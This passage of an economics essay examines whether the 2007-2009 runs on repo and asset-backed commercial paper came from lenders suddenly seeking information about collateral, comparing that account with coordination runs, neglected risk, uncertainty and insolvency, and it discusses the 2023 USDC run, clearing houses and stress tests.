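Tri-party haircuts gave little warning that lenders were leaving. According to the International Capital Market Association, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that haircuts on structured securities and corporate bonds rose only from 3 or 4 percent in 2007 to between 5 and 7 percent in 2009. That increase reduced the amount a borrower could raise on $100 of bonds by about $3. Over roughly the same period, money funds and securities lenders withdrew $93 of every $100 they had lent against securitized bonds.

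In *Repo Runs*, Copeland, Martin and Walker (2014) used confidential data on the tri-party market from July 2008 to January 2010. For most borrowers, haircuts and the amount of lending were surprisingly stable. The main exception was Lehman Brothers, whose tri-party funding fell sharply in September 2008. Copeland and colleagues conclude that there was no system-wide run on repo. In a 2010 version of the paper, they suggest that tri-party runs "may occur precipitously, like traditional bank runs," without a large rise in haircuts beforehand.

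Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a possible reason from work by Antoine Martin, David Skeie and Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden. Bilateral lenders negotiate the haircut on each trade, so they can raise it gradually as they become more worried. Tri-party lenders fix haircuts in agreements with the clearing bank and seldom revise them, so a worried tri-party lender is more likely to stop lending altogether. Money funds have another reason to leave, because regulations limit how many illiquid or long-term securities they may hold. If a borrower failed, a fund might be stuck with bonds it couldn't sell quickly, and a larger haircut would not solve that problem.

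Copeland and colleagues found stability at a time when dealers already had official help, so we can't tell from their data what would have happened without it. The data begin almost a year after August 2007 and four months after the Federal Reserve started emergency lending to dealers. Dealers that might otherwise have lost their private lenders could borrow from the Federal Reserve, and those lenders knew that they could.

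### How large was the unmeasured part?

Neither study of tri-party lending rules out a large run in the bilateral market, and how much that matters depends on the bilateral market's size. Tri-party repo peaked at $2.8 trillion, but estimates of its share of the American repo market vary widely. ICMA thinks it may have been almost two-thirds, which would imply a total market of about $4 trillion. A 2004 industry survey put the share at about a quarter, which would imply about $11 trillion. In *Haircuts*, Gorton and Metrick cite an estimate of 10 to 15 percent, which would imply $19 trillion to $28 trillion.

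Some of this confusion comes from counting the same money more than once. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the example of a money fund that lends $1 to a dealer, which lends it to a second dealer, which lends it to a hedge fund, with the same Treasury bonds as collateral for each loan. The repo loans total $3, but only $1 has come from outside. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore count only the money fund's dollar.

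Gorton and Metrick prefer to count all three loans. If the money fund wants its dollar back, the dealer that borrowed it can't instantly recover it from the next borrower. The net figure measures how much outside money the financial system could lose, while the gross figure is a better guide to how many firms might have to find cash at the same time. So a total of $10 trillion in repo loans doesn't mean that outside lenders had $10 trillion to withdraw.

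ICMA, an association for the firms that trade in these markets, also objects that Gorton and Metrick draw conclusions about the whole market from haircuts on highly structured securities, although Treasury and agency bonds were by far the largest pool of American collateral. ICMA overlooks the two classes of corporate bonds in the data, but haircuts on those hardly moved, which supports its main point that securitized bonds were a special case.

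ICMA also estimated that higher haircuts reduced European repo by less than 3 percent, while the market shrank by 28 percent between June 2007 and June 2009. Government bonds made up about 80 percent of European collateral, so the estimate is weak evidence about American mortgage bonds. It does suggest that lenders withdrew mostly in other ways. ICMA mentions lower credit limits, shorter loans and a refusal to accept certain collateral. This weakens Gorton and Metrick's claim that haircuts drove the crisis, but it also means that lenders can withdraw heavily even when haircuts rise only a little.

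### What dealers took to the Federal Reserve

Nobody recorded the amounts lent in bilateral repo, so Gorton, Laarits and Metrick (2018), in *The Run on Repo and the Fed's Response*, looked for indirect evidence. A dealer facing a higher haircut on a bond could sell it or borrow against it from the Federal Reserve, whose haircuts were low and hardly changed. If private lenders were withdrawing, dealers should have borrowed more from the Federal Reserve against the bonds whose haircuts were rising.

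Gorton and colleagues tested this on three emergency programs. The first, which began in December 2007, auctioned loans to banks. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve added overnight loans to dealers and a program that let dealers swap less liquid bonds for Treasury bonds for 28 days. After Lehman's bankruptcy, a dealer's use of the swap program against a type of collateral grew by about 0.23 percent of the dealer's total assets when the haircut on that collateral rose by 10 percentage points. For Goldman Sachs, that would be about $2.5 billion in a week. The effect was much smaller for the loans to banks and not statistically significant for the overnight loans. Before Lehman failed, rising haircuts did not noticeably increase borrowing from any of the three programs.

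The haircuts in this test came from the same dealer as before. If that dealer had been unusual, its haircuts probably would not have helped predict what other firms took to the Federal Reserve. The result answers part of the objection to relying on one dealer, but it doesn't show how much bilateral lenders withdrew. Some of the change after Lehman may also have come from new rules, because the Federal Reserve began accepting a wider range of bonds from dealers on September 14, 2008, the day before Lehman filed for bankruptcy.

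| Study | Lending it observes | Period | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorton and Metrick | Between dealers, from one dealer's records | January 2007 to January 2009 | Amounts, and haircuts at other dealers |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | From money funds and securities lenders, mostly tri-party | 2007 to early 2010, quarterly | Bilateral repo and changes within a quarter |
| Copeland and colleagues | Tri-party | July 2008 to January 2010 | Bilateral repo and the first year of the crisis |
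| Gorton and colleagues | From the Federal Reserve to banks and dealers | December 2007 to January 2009 | Amounts of private bilateral lending |

These studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Lenders became less willing to lend against securitized bonds without government backing, especially those that contained subprime mortgages, but kept lending against Treasury bonds. Gorton and colleagues note that even in their data, the haircut on Treasury bonds never rose above zero. The studies mainly disagree about how much bilateral lending disappeared, and the surviving data can't settle that.

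The clearest run in 2007 was on ABCP. Gorton and Metrick also date a first run on repo to August 2007 and a second to the failure of Lehman, but the evidence for the second is much better. In the second half of 2007, the average haircut in their data was still below 4 percent, and outside lenders were providing more repo against securitized bonds than before.

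## Was it a switch in information, or something else?

A lender may refuse to renew a loan because she suspects that someone else knows more about the collateral. She may also refuse because she expects other lenders to leave, has just noticed a risk she used to ignore, or thinks the borrower is broke. Trading records look much the same in all four cases. To support the information account, we need evidence that we wouldn't expect under the other three.

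### What the information account predicts

If Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom are right, lenders should do little investigating before a shock. Afterwards some should start, and the rest should worry about dealing with lenders who now know more than they do. Frightened lenders should reduce the amount they lend before they raise the interest rate. Traders' valuations of similar debt should diverge, because each trader now relies on her own judgment.

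The lack of investigation before 2007 is only weak evidence of a switch in information, since a lender who trusts a guarantee has no reason to investigate either. The evidence for the prediction about amounts and interest rates is mixed. Many repo lenders raised haircuts or stopped lending, as expected, but in the ABCP market yields rose sharply before programs lost their lenders.

It is also hard to test whether lenders started investigating, because in the theory they can leave without doing so. The earlier sections gave the value of information for a buyer who would otherwise accept the security. Dang and colleagues have a second formula for a buyer who would otherwise refuse it. Checking helps her only if it shows that the security is worth more than its price, so the value of checking is E[max(s(x) − p, 0)].

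Suppose an overnight note promises 100 but has a 2 percent chance of paying only 50, so it is worth 99 on average. At a price of 99, checking first saves a lender 0.98 on average. At 99.99, she won't buy it unchecked, and checking would gain her only 0.01 if the note turned out to be sound, which is hardly worth the effort. Few borrowers can pay 1 percent interest for a single night, so a lender with doubts like these will usually leave without checking. Many ABCP lenders did leave without examining anything, which fits the theory but fits ordinary fear of default equally well.

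Some of the theory's supporters include its prediction in their definition of a crisis. Chousakos, Gorton and Ordoñez (2020), in *The Macroprudential Role of Stock Markets*, call a financial crisis "an event of sudden information acquisition" about the collateral behind short-term debt. This definition may help organize a model, but whether investors acquired information in 2007 is still an open question.

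### Similar bonds with very different prices

Holmstrom's main evidence for the third prediction is a graph from Perraudin and Wu's *Determinants of Asset-Backed Security Prices in Crisis Periods* (2008). They collected monthly prices of bonds in a Merrill Lynch index between December 1996 and January 2008, including bonds backed by home equity loans, the category that contained subprime mortgages. For each month, they estimated what a typical bond with a given rating and maturity should cost and measured how far each bond's price was from that estimate. If a typical AA bond cost 90 and a particular one cost 70, the error was −20.

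The errors grew much larger from May and June 2007, when the crisis hit. By the end of the period, they ranged from −40 to +30 for AA home equity bonds with a face value of about 100. Holmstrom suspects that traders had previously relied on ratings and on the same few valuation models. He thinks that after the trouble at the two Bear Stearns funds, everyone had to rely on their own experience and expertise. If everyone had simply learned that the bonds were worth less, he would have expected prices to settle at a lower common level.

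Perraudin and Wu checked whether differences in liquidity or risk could explain the errors. Home equity bonds whose quoted prices rarely changed, a sign that they were hard to trade, tended to be cheaper. A bond's size had no consistent effect, and its exposure to stock market risks explained little. During the crisis, bonds that had been downgraded in the previous year sold for far less than other bonds with their new rating, which suggests that investors expected further downgrades.

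In an earlier crisis in bonds backed by manufactured-home loans, downgraded bonds sold for more than other bonds with the same rating. That makes sense if investors trust the rating agencies, since a bond that has just fallen from AA to A is probably one of the better A bonds. Perraudin and Wu conclude that in 2007 the market lost confidence in the agencies' ratings.

This is good evidence that a rating was no longer enough to price a bond. It is weaker evidence that traders disagreed, because the data contain only one price per bond each month. Prices would scatter the same way even if every investor learned the same facts about which bonds had the worst mortgages behind them. Holmstrom describes the data as prices from bilateral trades, but Perraudin and Wu used prices that Merrill Lynch supplied for its index. The errors also grew gradually, so the graph doesn't show a sudden switch on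 the day of any particular announcement.

### Were subprime prices too low?

The ABX indices track the price of insurance on subprime bonds. Each index covers 20 tranches from the same half-year with the same original rating. When an index is at 95, a buyer of insurance pays 5 percent up front plus a regular fee, so a lower index means more expensive insurance.

The lower-rated indices fell below 75 in February 2007 (Saleuddin and Jansson, 2021, *Revisiting Subprime Pricing Irrationality During the Global Financial Crisis*). The AAA indices stayed near 100 until July. This fits the information account, in which junior debt becomes worth investigating first because its cushion is thin. When the AAA indices fell, the one covering the oldest deals fell least. Holmstrom explains that many borrowers in older deals had refinanced while house prices were rising, and some of that money had strengthened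 the bondholders' cushion. The later deals may also have contained worse loans.

*How to Test the Accuracy of the ABX* (Salmon, 2007) discusses a calculation by two Wachovia analysts, who found that by December 2007 the prices of the AAA indices implied losses of about 49 percent on the subprime mortgages of 2006. Losses would be about that large if every borrower defaulted and the lenders recovered half of what they were owed. Most Wall Street analysts expected losses of 10 to 15 percent.

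Stanton and Wallace (2011), in *The Bear's Lair*, find that AAA prices during the crisis were inconsistent with any reasonable assumption about defaults. Price changes were only weakly related to how the mortgages performed, but they were related to short selling of shares in investment banks with large mortgage holdings. Stanton and Wallace suggest that firms selling insurance against mortgage losses were short of capital, which would have made the insurance expensive however the mortgages performed. Something similar can happen to hurricane insurance after a bad storm.

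Their calculations depend on how quickly borrowers repay. Collin-Dufresne (2009), in *Discussion of "The Bear's Lair"*, notes that an early version assumed that 25 percent of borrowers would prepay, the historical rate, when the rate for subprime borrowers was probably closer to zero. Suppose a price implies losses of $40 on a $100 pool of mortgages. If each default costs half the loan, $80 of mortgages must default. That is impossible if borrowers have already repaid $25, because only $75 would be left. With no prepayments, it is possible, though disastrous.

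Saleuddin and Jansson add that Stanton and Wallace's simple model assumes that every borrower who doesn't default repays in full after one year. This assumption makes a big difference, because if 15 percent of the remaining borrowers default each year, 15 percent have defaulted after one year and 56 percent after five. Saleuddin and Jansson found that a simple model with more realistic assumptions fitted the observed AAA prices. They also found that prices tended to fall when more borrowers fell behind on their payments, especially if the AAA tranches had little cushion left. This held after they allowed for employment, house prices, bank share prices and other general conditions.

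A price can follow the mortgages closely and still be too low. Saleuddin and Jansson accept that, with hindsight, prices had fallen too far by the time they bottomed out in early 2009. They point out that investors could not have counted on the government's huge rescue, so the low prices don't prove that investors were irrational.

Their account of how traders valued the bonds is more useful for our question. Before 2007, traders mostly used models in which rising house prices let 30 to 40 percent of subprime borrowers prepay each year, with few losses from default. Once prices fell, those models stopped working, and traders began to track how many borrowers were one, two or three months behind and how often each group went on to default. So some people in the market did start examining the mortgages. But much of what they studied came from regular reports on the deals, so this doesn't show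 that anyone had a private advantage.

Collin-Dufresne has evidence from outside the mortgage market that scarce capital also mattered. An investor who buys a company's bond and insures it against default should earn roughly the interest rate on safe loans. During the crisis, this combination paid more than the interbank rate, by about 2 percentage points for companies with good credit and about 7 points for riskier ones. Both halves of the trade concern the same company, so better information about the company can't explain the difference. Investors who wanted to exploit it needed more of their own money, because haircuts had risen from 5 percent in June 2007 to between 20 and 25 percent in February 2009. Traders' borrowing costs had also risen.

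Investors could also buy insurance on portfolios of corporate debt that would pay out only if more than 60 percent of the companies with good credit defaulted. It cost more than 1 percent a year during the crisis, though Collin-Dufresne observes that the insurer might not still be around to pay. He thinks buyers wanted the collateral payments they would receive whenever the disaster began to look more likely. Prices of very safe debt in a crisis therefore reflect much more than what investors know about the assets. He suggests several causes, including higher expected losses, banks' need to reduce borrowing, and a loss of faith in specialists.

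### Did better information make banks riskier?

If bank debt becomes information-sensitive in a crisis, what analysts know about a bank should matter more then than in good times. Brancati and Macchiavelli (2019) tested this in *The information sensitivity of debt in good and bad times*. They found that people produced more precise information about banks when the crisis began. Precise information strengthened the effect of the market's expectations on a bank's default risk, and it raised that risk further for banks already expected to do badly. Both effects were weak in good times.

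This evidence is closer to the theory's central claim than the bond prices are, because the same kind of information had different effects before and during the crisis. But a model in which each lender fears that the others will withdraw could also produce this pattern, because when everyone has precise information that a bank is weak, each lender can be more confident that the others will leave.

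Evidence from ordinary lending also suggests that information improves in bad times. *Bad Times, Good Credit* (Becker, Bos and Roszbach, 2019) used the internal ratings of a large Swedish bank and found that the bank was better at telling good corporate borrowers from bad ones in downturns. The bank may have investigated more carefully, or the recession may have exposed the weak firms.

A 2020 review article by Dang and colleagues, first released as a working paper in 2019, collects several kinds of evidence. In some crises, institutions and less sophisticated investors differed in how much information they produced. In other crises, lenders renewed the debt of only some banks. Other researchers studied how debt responded when regulation or new credit default swaps changed what investors could learn. Many of these studies concern corporate and municipal bonds, which investors can resell to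 one another. The theory is about newly issued debt that falls due within days, so the bond studies test its broad idea more than its exact mechanism.

### Lenders who are afraid of one another

The oldest formal alternative to a switch in information is Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's 1983 model, in which a run can start without any news about the assets. A bank promises depositors cash on demand but holds assets that take time to pay off. Suppose it owes $1 to each of 100 depositors, and its loans will eventually pay $110 but would bring in only $80 today. The bank can pay everyone if they wait, but if they all demand their money today, the first 80 get $1 each and the last 20 get nothing. So it makes sense for each depositor to wait if the others wait and to run if the others run, even though everyone knows exactly what the loans are worth.

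Zhiguo He and Wei Xiong extended this idea to debt that matures at different times, and Schroth and colleagues later fitted He and Xiong's model to the ABCP runs. Antoine Martin, David Skeie and Ernst-Ludwig von Thadden built a similar model of repo. As von Thadden explains in his comment on Holmstrom's paper, the borrowers in this model fund long-term investments with short-term loans, and the profits give them some cash to survive withdrawals.

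In this model, lenders run on a borrower only if the borrower couldn't survive the run and each lender would be better off leaving if enough others left. If a dealer owes 100 tonight and can raise 105 from cash and bond sales, no lender has to worry about being last. If it can raise only 90, a run can start for almost any reason, including a rumor or otherwise harmless news about collateral.

Von Thadden objects that Holmstrom pays too little attention to maturity. In his view, investors who had been collecting interest regularly came to believe that their whole principal was at stake. This happened to ABCP programs after August 2007, tri-party repo after March 2008 and money funds after September 2008. He says this sudden unraveling is missing from Holmstrom's account but doesn't contradict it.

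Holmstrom notes that money fund investors seem unconcerned about swings in interest rates but may run if a fund is about to fall below $1 a share. He sees this as support for the information view, because doubts about the collateral matter more to these investors than changes in income. But von Thadden would expect the same behavior, since the principal is so much larger than the interest.

The comparison between SIVs and securities-arbitrage programs is more helpful, because they held similar assets but lenders were much more likely to run on the SIVs, which lacked full credit lines. With a full credit line, a bank had promised to pay, so a lender didn't need to fear being last and also had less reason to ask about the assets. The comparison therefore shows how much the backing mattered, but not which of these effects was more important.

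Fear that other lenders will withdraw doesn't explain why the runs began in August 2007, since in principle it could have started them in any month. In Ahnert and Bertsch's *A Wake-Up Call Theory of Contagion*, the trigger is a crisis in another region, which prompts investors to reconsider their own and look for information about a shock that may affect both. The crisis can spread even if they learn that their region isn't exposed. This resembles the early ABCP runs, when trouble anywhere in the market made runs more likely.

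Holmstrom thinks the panic began with an information event, but he concedes that once a run is under way, fire sales and links between firms make it hard to tell what is driving it. He also argues that Martin and colleagues' model supports his general point. Tri-party haircuts did not adjust as doubts grew, which kept the market liquid for longer, but lenders then withdrew completely from Lehman.

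### Risks that nobody considered

Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny have a simpler explanation for why nobody asked questions, and it doesn't require some investors to know more than others. In their models, investors ignore some unlikely bad outcomes altogether, and financial firms respond by creating large amounts of debt that looks safe as long as those outcomes don't happen. When news brings the neglected risk to investors' attention, they realize they hold too much of the debt and try to get rid of it.

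Plenty of evidence suggests that people underestimated the risk. Rating models gave little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, and the models traders used before 2007 worked badly when prices fell. Collin-Dufresne recalls that BBB subprime tranches were worth their full face value in 2006. According to Saleuddin and Jansson, only three of the 160 BBB and BBB− bonds behind the ABX indices had any principal left by October 2020.

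Holmstrom agrees with part of this. He writes that issuers created huge amounts of AAA debt assuming that mortgage risks were relatively independent, as they had been since the Depression. He sees nothing wrong with making AAA bonds from subprime loans, but thinks there turned out to be too many of these bonds when an unexpected shock hit everything at once.

The two accounts are compatible if a neglected risk makes checking look less valuable than it is. They still disagree about whether the calm before the crisis was good. In the information account, lenders were right to save the cost of checking. But if they were overlooking the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices, they might have been better off checking.

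Holmstrom also discusses a related explanation, in which investors can't see an asset's value changing and learn only that it has crossed some threshold. Suppose a bond keeps its AAA rating while its value slides from 100 to 90, then loses the rating at 89. Investors learn about the whole decline at once, and the price drops suddenly even though no trader had better information than the rest. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy developed a model of this kind in 1994. Holmstrom argues that this explanation can't account for the complete collapse in new issues of some securities, or for the scatter in Perraudin and Wu's graph. His point about new issues is the stronger one, because investors who learn that bonds are worth less should still buy new ones at a lower price. The scatter, however, could appear if the hidden losses differed from bond to bond.

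### Odds that nobody knew

Investors in 2007 may have recognized that something could go wrong without having any idea how likely it was. In their 2008 work on flights to quality, Ricardo Caballero and Arvind Krishnamurthy study investors who can't assign probabilities to a new danger and so prepare for the worst.

Suppose either of two banks might need an emergency loan of $10, but not both. A shared reserve of $10 would be enough. If neither bank knows the odds, and each plans for being the one in trouble, each will want its own $10. Together they are preparing for both to need the loan, which can't happen, and the extra $10 they hoard isn't available to lend to anyone else.

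Investors in ABCP had good reason to feel this way. They had no recent defaults to learn from, and then BNP Paribas announced that it could not value some assets at all. Collin-Dufresne lists aversion to this kind of uncertainty as one cause of the fall in AAA prices, and thinks it was especially strong for subprime bonds.

In principle, we could distinguish this account from Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom's by making the assets easier to investigate. That should reassure lenders who are afraid of unknown odds, because they could find out what they are dealing with. In the information account, it can frighten uninformed lenders, because the other party to the trade is more likely to have checked. In the hedge fund example, a bank could borrow more when the fund found it harder to check. Prices and haircuts alone can't distinguish the two accounts, because both kinds of lender would demand a bigger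 cushion after bad news.

### Perhaps the borrowers really were insolvent

In 2009, Martin Hellwig put much of the blame on banks and SIVs that had financed long-term assets with short-term debt and very little equity, which left little to absorb the losses when the assets fell in value. In their 2013 book *The Bankers' New Clothes*, Anat Admati and Hellwig argue that banks borrow far too much and that government guarantees encourage them to do so. On this view, lenders didn't ask questions before the crisis because they expected someone else to cover any losses, and they ran once they had reason to doubt that the borrower or its guarantor could pay.

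One deal's history shows that the fear was reasonable. Saleuddin and Jansson followed Morgan Stanley ABS Capital I Trust 2006-WMC2, one of the 20 deals behind the ABX indices for early 2006. The cushion in the table is the share of the original pool that could be lost before the tranche lost anything.

| Original rating of the tranche | Cushion below it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AAA (last in line for repayment) | 18.7% | Still partly unpaid and rated CC, close to default |
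| AA+ | 15.3% | Wiped out by February 2010 |
| AA | 12.5% | Wiped out by August 2009 |
| A | 7.6% | Wiped out by February 2009 |
| BBB | 3.8% | Wiped out by September 2008 |
| BBB− | 2.8% | Wiped out by August 2008 |

In late 2007, most analysts expected losses of 10 to 15 percent. Even those losses would have destroyed the A tranche, and losses near the top of that range would have destroyed most of the AA tranche too. Someone lending to an SIV that held such tranches had reason to worry even without suspecting that some traders were better informed.

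The AAA line also casts doubt on the low AAA losses that Gorton and Ordoñez cited to argue that the shock was small. Saleuddin and Jansson explain that the most senior bonds in these deals generally aren't written down, even when the remaining mortgages clearly can't repay them. The default may not officially occur until final maturity, which can be 30 years after the mortgage losses. Recorded losses could therefore be low in 2011 even if it was nearly certain that some AAA bonds would never be fully repaid.

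Guarantees also help to explain which ABCP programs had runs, since runs were much less common where the sponsor had made a strong promise to pay. But insolvency is a poor explanation for the trouble in credit card and car loan securities, whose borrowers had not stopped paying. It can explain that trouble only if the insolvency was among the dealers and banks that held or guaranteed the securities, and Gorton and Metrick's evidence about the interbank gap points to them.

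Holmstrom's answer to Admati and Hellwig is that their remedy could reduce the supply of debt that people use almost like cash. Suppose banks hold assets of 100 and finance them with 95 of debt. If they have to reduce the debt to 80, it becomes much safer, but people have 15 fewer units of it to use. He says it is unclear how to compare a smaller amount of safer debt with a larger amount of riskier debt. In making this argument, he doesn't dispute the claim that banks had too little equity in 2007. Banks could also meet such a requirement by selling new shares and buying more assets. With assets of about 119, they could keep the full 95 of debt and still finance a fifth of their assets with equity.

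### A digital dollar in March 2023

A later run, on USDC, is a cleaner comparison because investors knew much more about the possible loss. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer, Circle, promises to redeem for $1. Circle backs it with reserves, mostly short-term Treasury bills and bank deposits. Like a money fund, USDC was useful because holders could treat each token as a dollar and ignore the reserves.

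Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. That night Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, said that $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was held at the bank. USDC fell below 88 cents on Saturday. On Sunday, the US government said it would protect all of the bank's deposits, and by Monday USDC was trading close to $1 again.

In one respect this looks like a switch to information-sensitive debt. Circle had already named Silicon Valley Bank as one of its banks, but few holders had any reason to care until the bank failed. The information they then wanted was public, though. Traders may have disagreed about Circle's other banks or about what the government would do, but anyone could work out that if the whole $3.3 billion at Silicon Valley Bank disappeared, the reserves would still cover about 92 cents of each token.

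The price fell below 92 cents anyway, as we would expect in a run. Holders who redeem first get $1, so the remaining holders bear the entire loss.

| Tokens already redeemed at $1 | Reserves left if the deposits are lost | Reserves per remaining token |
|---|---|---|
| None | $36.7 billion | 92 cents |
| $12.5 billion | $24.2 billion | 88 cents |
| $20 billion | $16.7 billion | 84 cents |
| $30 billion | $6.7 billion | 67 cents |

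A holder who was sure the deposits were gone, and who expected others to redeem $12.5 billion before she could, would have valued her tokens at 88 cents each. Banks were closed for the weekend, and Coinbase, a large exchange, had suspended conversions of USDC into dollars. Anyone who wanted to cash out had to find a buyer willing to wait until at least Monday to redeem. Some of the discount may simply have been the price of immediate cash.

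This episode therefore fits von Thadden's emphasis on who can get out first better than it fits a fear of informed traders. It is only one case, and the speed of the recovery doesn't help to choose between the two explanations, because the government's promise removed both the reason to redeem early and the reason to investigate the reserves. Some holders still didn't come back, and the amount of USDC in circulation fell by several billion dollars over the following weeks, although each token was worth $1 again.

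## How does a market stop asking questions again?

Circle's announcement about its reserves started the run on USDC, and a government promise ended it. Publishing more facts can calm lenders if the facts are favorable, but each lender has to believe them and expect the others to believe them too.

Suppose a dealer owes 10 to each of ten lenders and can raise 60 in cash by tomorrow, so it survives if no more than six withdraw. It publishes a full account of its bonds, and all ten lenders read it and conclude the bonds are sound. But each suspects that most of the others didn't read it or didn't believe it. A lender who expects seven others to withdraw should withdraw too, so the dealer can lose all ten lenders even though they all think its bonds are sound.

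A guarantee avoids this problem as long as the lender trusts the guarantor, which was too much to ask in the case of IKB.

Holmstrom uses similar reasoning to criticize the US government's plan in the fall of 2008 to use its emergency fund to buy banks' bad assets. For the plan to work, enough people would have had to believe the cleanup was complete, and they might still have worried about whatever the banks had kept. There was also no good way to find out what the assets were worth.

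Suppose a bank has assets recorded at 100 and debts of 95, and lenders fear that the assets hide losses of up to 12. If the government buys the most suspicious 30 at their true value, the bank gets cash but is no richer, and lenders still have to judge the other 70. If the government instead puts in 10 of new capital, the bank can absorb losses of 15, so lenders don't need to know where the losses are.

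### Clearing houses

American banks found a way to add backing long before the Federal Reserve existed. In the second half of the 19th century, banks in many cities belonged to a clearing house, an association through which they settled checks drawn on one another. In a panic, a member short of cash could hand over some of its assets as collateral and receive loan certificates, which other members accepted in place of cash.

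Suppose a bank pledged loans with a face value of $100 for $75 of certificates and then failed, and the loans brought in only $55. The other members would share the $20 loss. Holmstrom describes this as turning each bank's debt into a shared obligation of all the members. The clearing house also stopped publishing figures for individual banks, so depositors could no longer pick out the weakest one and run on it.

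Once the certificates traded at face value again, the clearing house went back to publishing the figures. Holmstrom asks why it didn't make the stronger arrangement permanent. Gary Gorton and Donald Mullineaux argued in 1987 that depositors and fellow members had more reason to monitor banks when the banks were separate. Holmstrom adds that if depositors ran on the whole association, nobody would be left to rescue it, whereas one bank's failure could serve as an early warning.

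The banks may have been less united than this account implies. *Close but Not a Central Bank* used data on individual members of the New York Clearing House and found that they probably did not take a common approach to panics. *Clearinghouse loan certificates as interbank loans in the United States, 1860–1913* points out that certificates resembled loans between member banks when they didn't circulate among the public. The central organization generally did not act alone as a lender of last resort.

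Gorton and Ellis Tallman have likened these rescues to modern bailouts. A critique from the Cato Institute raises a more basic objection, that clearing houses sometimes rescued big banks but never insolvent ones, and went to great lengths to establish that a bank was solvent before lending to it. If so, depositors could stop asking questions partly because other bankers, with their own money at stake, were checking the banks, even though the clearing houses kept what they found from the public.

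### The Federal Reserve and government guarantees

The Federal Reserve's emergency programs also gave lenders something they didn't need to examine. In the earlier repo example, a dealer with $100 of bonds could borrow only $55 once the haircut reached 45 percent. If the Federal Reserve lends the dealer $90 of Treasury bonds in exchange for those bonds, the dealer can borrow $90, because lenders accept Treasury bonds without a haircut. Like the clearing houses, the Federal Reserve kept individual borrowers' names secret at the time. It published them in December 2010 because Congress required it to.

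But the dealer has to return the Treasury bonds after 28 days, and it still bears any loss on its own bonds. Swaps like this help a firm short of cash more than one short of capital, and they did not save Lehman. After Lehman failed, the Treasury guaranteed money fund shares and bought shares in the large banks.

Holmstrom defends such rescues as less costly than private precautions. A government can wait for a severe shortage of safe collateral and then supply more, backed by taxes, while private firms would have to tie up money in advance for an emergency that might never come. He says this holds if one ignores moral hazard, the tendency of firms to take more risk when they expect a rescue. That caveat is important because banks had already taken a lot of risk through their commercial paper programs.

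Gorton and Ordoñez find that a rescue also helps more if it comes before lenders start checking collateral. In an example with 100 firms, each firm pledges land as collateral and could use a loan of 100. After a shock, 80 of them have good land, but nobody knows which. With the numbers used earlier, each firm can borrow 50 without inspection. Gorton and Ordoñez model a government guarantee as a policy that makes some of the bad land good. Here it does so for 12 of the 20 bad pieces, without revealing which.

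| | Total lending before the policy | Total lending after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has checked the land | 5,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Lenders have already checked it | 8,000 | 9,200 | 1,200 |

If nobody has checked the land, the policy raises every firm's chance of having good land to 92 percent, which is enough for a full loan. If lenders have already checked, the 80 firms with good land don't need help, and the policy can help only 12 more firms borrow. Gorton and Ordoñez suggest that the government could discourage checking after a shock by lending firms the difference between what they need and what they can borrow without inspection. But most of the rescues of 2008 began after lenders had become suspicious.

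### Two stress tests

In a stress test, regulators estimate how much a bank would lose in a bad recession and whether it would have enough capital left. Holmstrom credits the 2009 American test with helping to end the crisis there and considers the 2011 European test a failure.

| | United States, 2009 | Europe, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with published results | 19 | 90 |
| What regulators disclosed | Estimated losses on each type of loan and the capital needed, bank by bank | Results for each bank and its holdings of government debt, country by country |
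| Shortfall | About $75 billion, at ten banks | €2.5 billion, at eight banks |
| Who would fill it | The Treasury, if private investors would not | National governments, some of them in trouble themselves |
| What followed | Nine of the ten banks met their targets without new Treasury money | Interest rates on weaker governments' debt rose, and Dexia, which had passed, needed a rescue in October |

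The European regulators did not consider a Greek default, which was what investors were worried about. Holmstrom says this omission made the estimated need for capital implausibly small. Investors could use the detailed data to work out the cost of a default themselves, but this did not calm them and may have helped raise governments' borrowing costs. Holmstrom calls transparency without remedial action "a prescription for disaster," though he concedes that Europe may not have had the money to recapitalize its banks.

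The American regulators also published a great deal, so the comparison isn't evidence that secrecy works better. Holmstrom himself says the American process had to be somewhat transparent, because enough of the public had to believe the banks would have enough capital. The $75 billion figure was large enough to be believable, and the Treasury had promised to cover whatever the banks could not raise. Conditions differed too, since by May 2009 financial markets were already recovering, whereas in Europe the main worry was the government debt that banks held as a safe asset.

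Holmstrom's best example of a vague promise that worked is from July 2012, when Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. If Draghi had promised €500 billion, analysts could have argued about whether Italy and Spain might need €600 billion. Holmstrom thinks the lack of detail was a key reason the promise worked, along with the knowledge that Germany stood behind it. That September, the bank published conditions for buying government bonds but set no limit on the amount. So the promise may have worked less because it was vague than because nobody could calculate when the money would run out.

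For the future, Holmstrom favors higher capital requirements and regular stress tests. He would publish more of the results in good times, when a weak bank can suffer for its imprudence without causing a panic, and less in bad times. His evidence for publishing less in bad times is Machiavelli's *The Prince*, presumably cited as a joke. Varying disclosure this way would be hard, because if regulators publish results every year and then stop, investors will probably assume that the results are bad.

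### Investors who may have to pay

After the crisis, European rules made it possible to impose a failing bank's losses on its bondholders instead of taxpayers. Philipp Hildebrand, a former head of the Swiss National Bank, explains in a comment published with Holmstrom's paper that these bondholders at times face the same kind of risk as shareholders, so it is rational for them to want more information.

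Hildebrand singles out the question of which assets the bank has already pledged to someone else. Suppose a bank owes 100 and its assets turn out to be worth 90. If nobody holds collateral, each lender recovers 90 percent. But if lenders owed 50 hold enough collateral to recover all of it, the others share the remaining 40 and recover only 80 percent. So a lender without collateral can't estimate her loss from the bank's total assets alone.

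Holmstrom and Hildebrand are partly talking about different lenders. A depositor whose money the government guarantees can ignore the bank's assets, but a rule that makes bondholders absorb losses gives them a reason to investigate. Such rules make a rescue cheaper for taxpayers but make it harder to return to a market in which nobody asks questions.

Some markets have moved toward more disclosure anyway. Banks that issue covered bonds, which are secured by a specific pool of assets, have to report on the pool regularly and in detail. Holmstrom's explanation is that when safe assets are scarce, giving lenders more information can be cheaper than giving them more collateral. Covered bonds require the best assets, though, so the bank's other lenders are left with worse ones.

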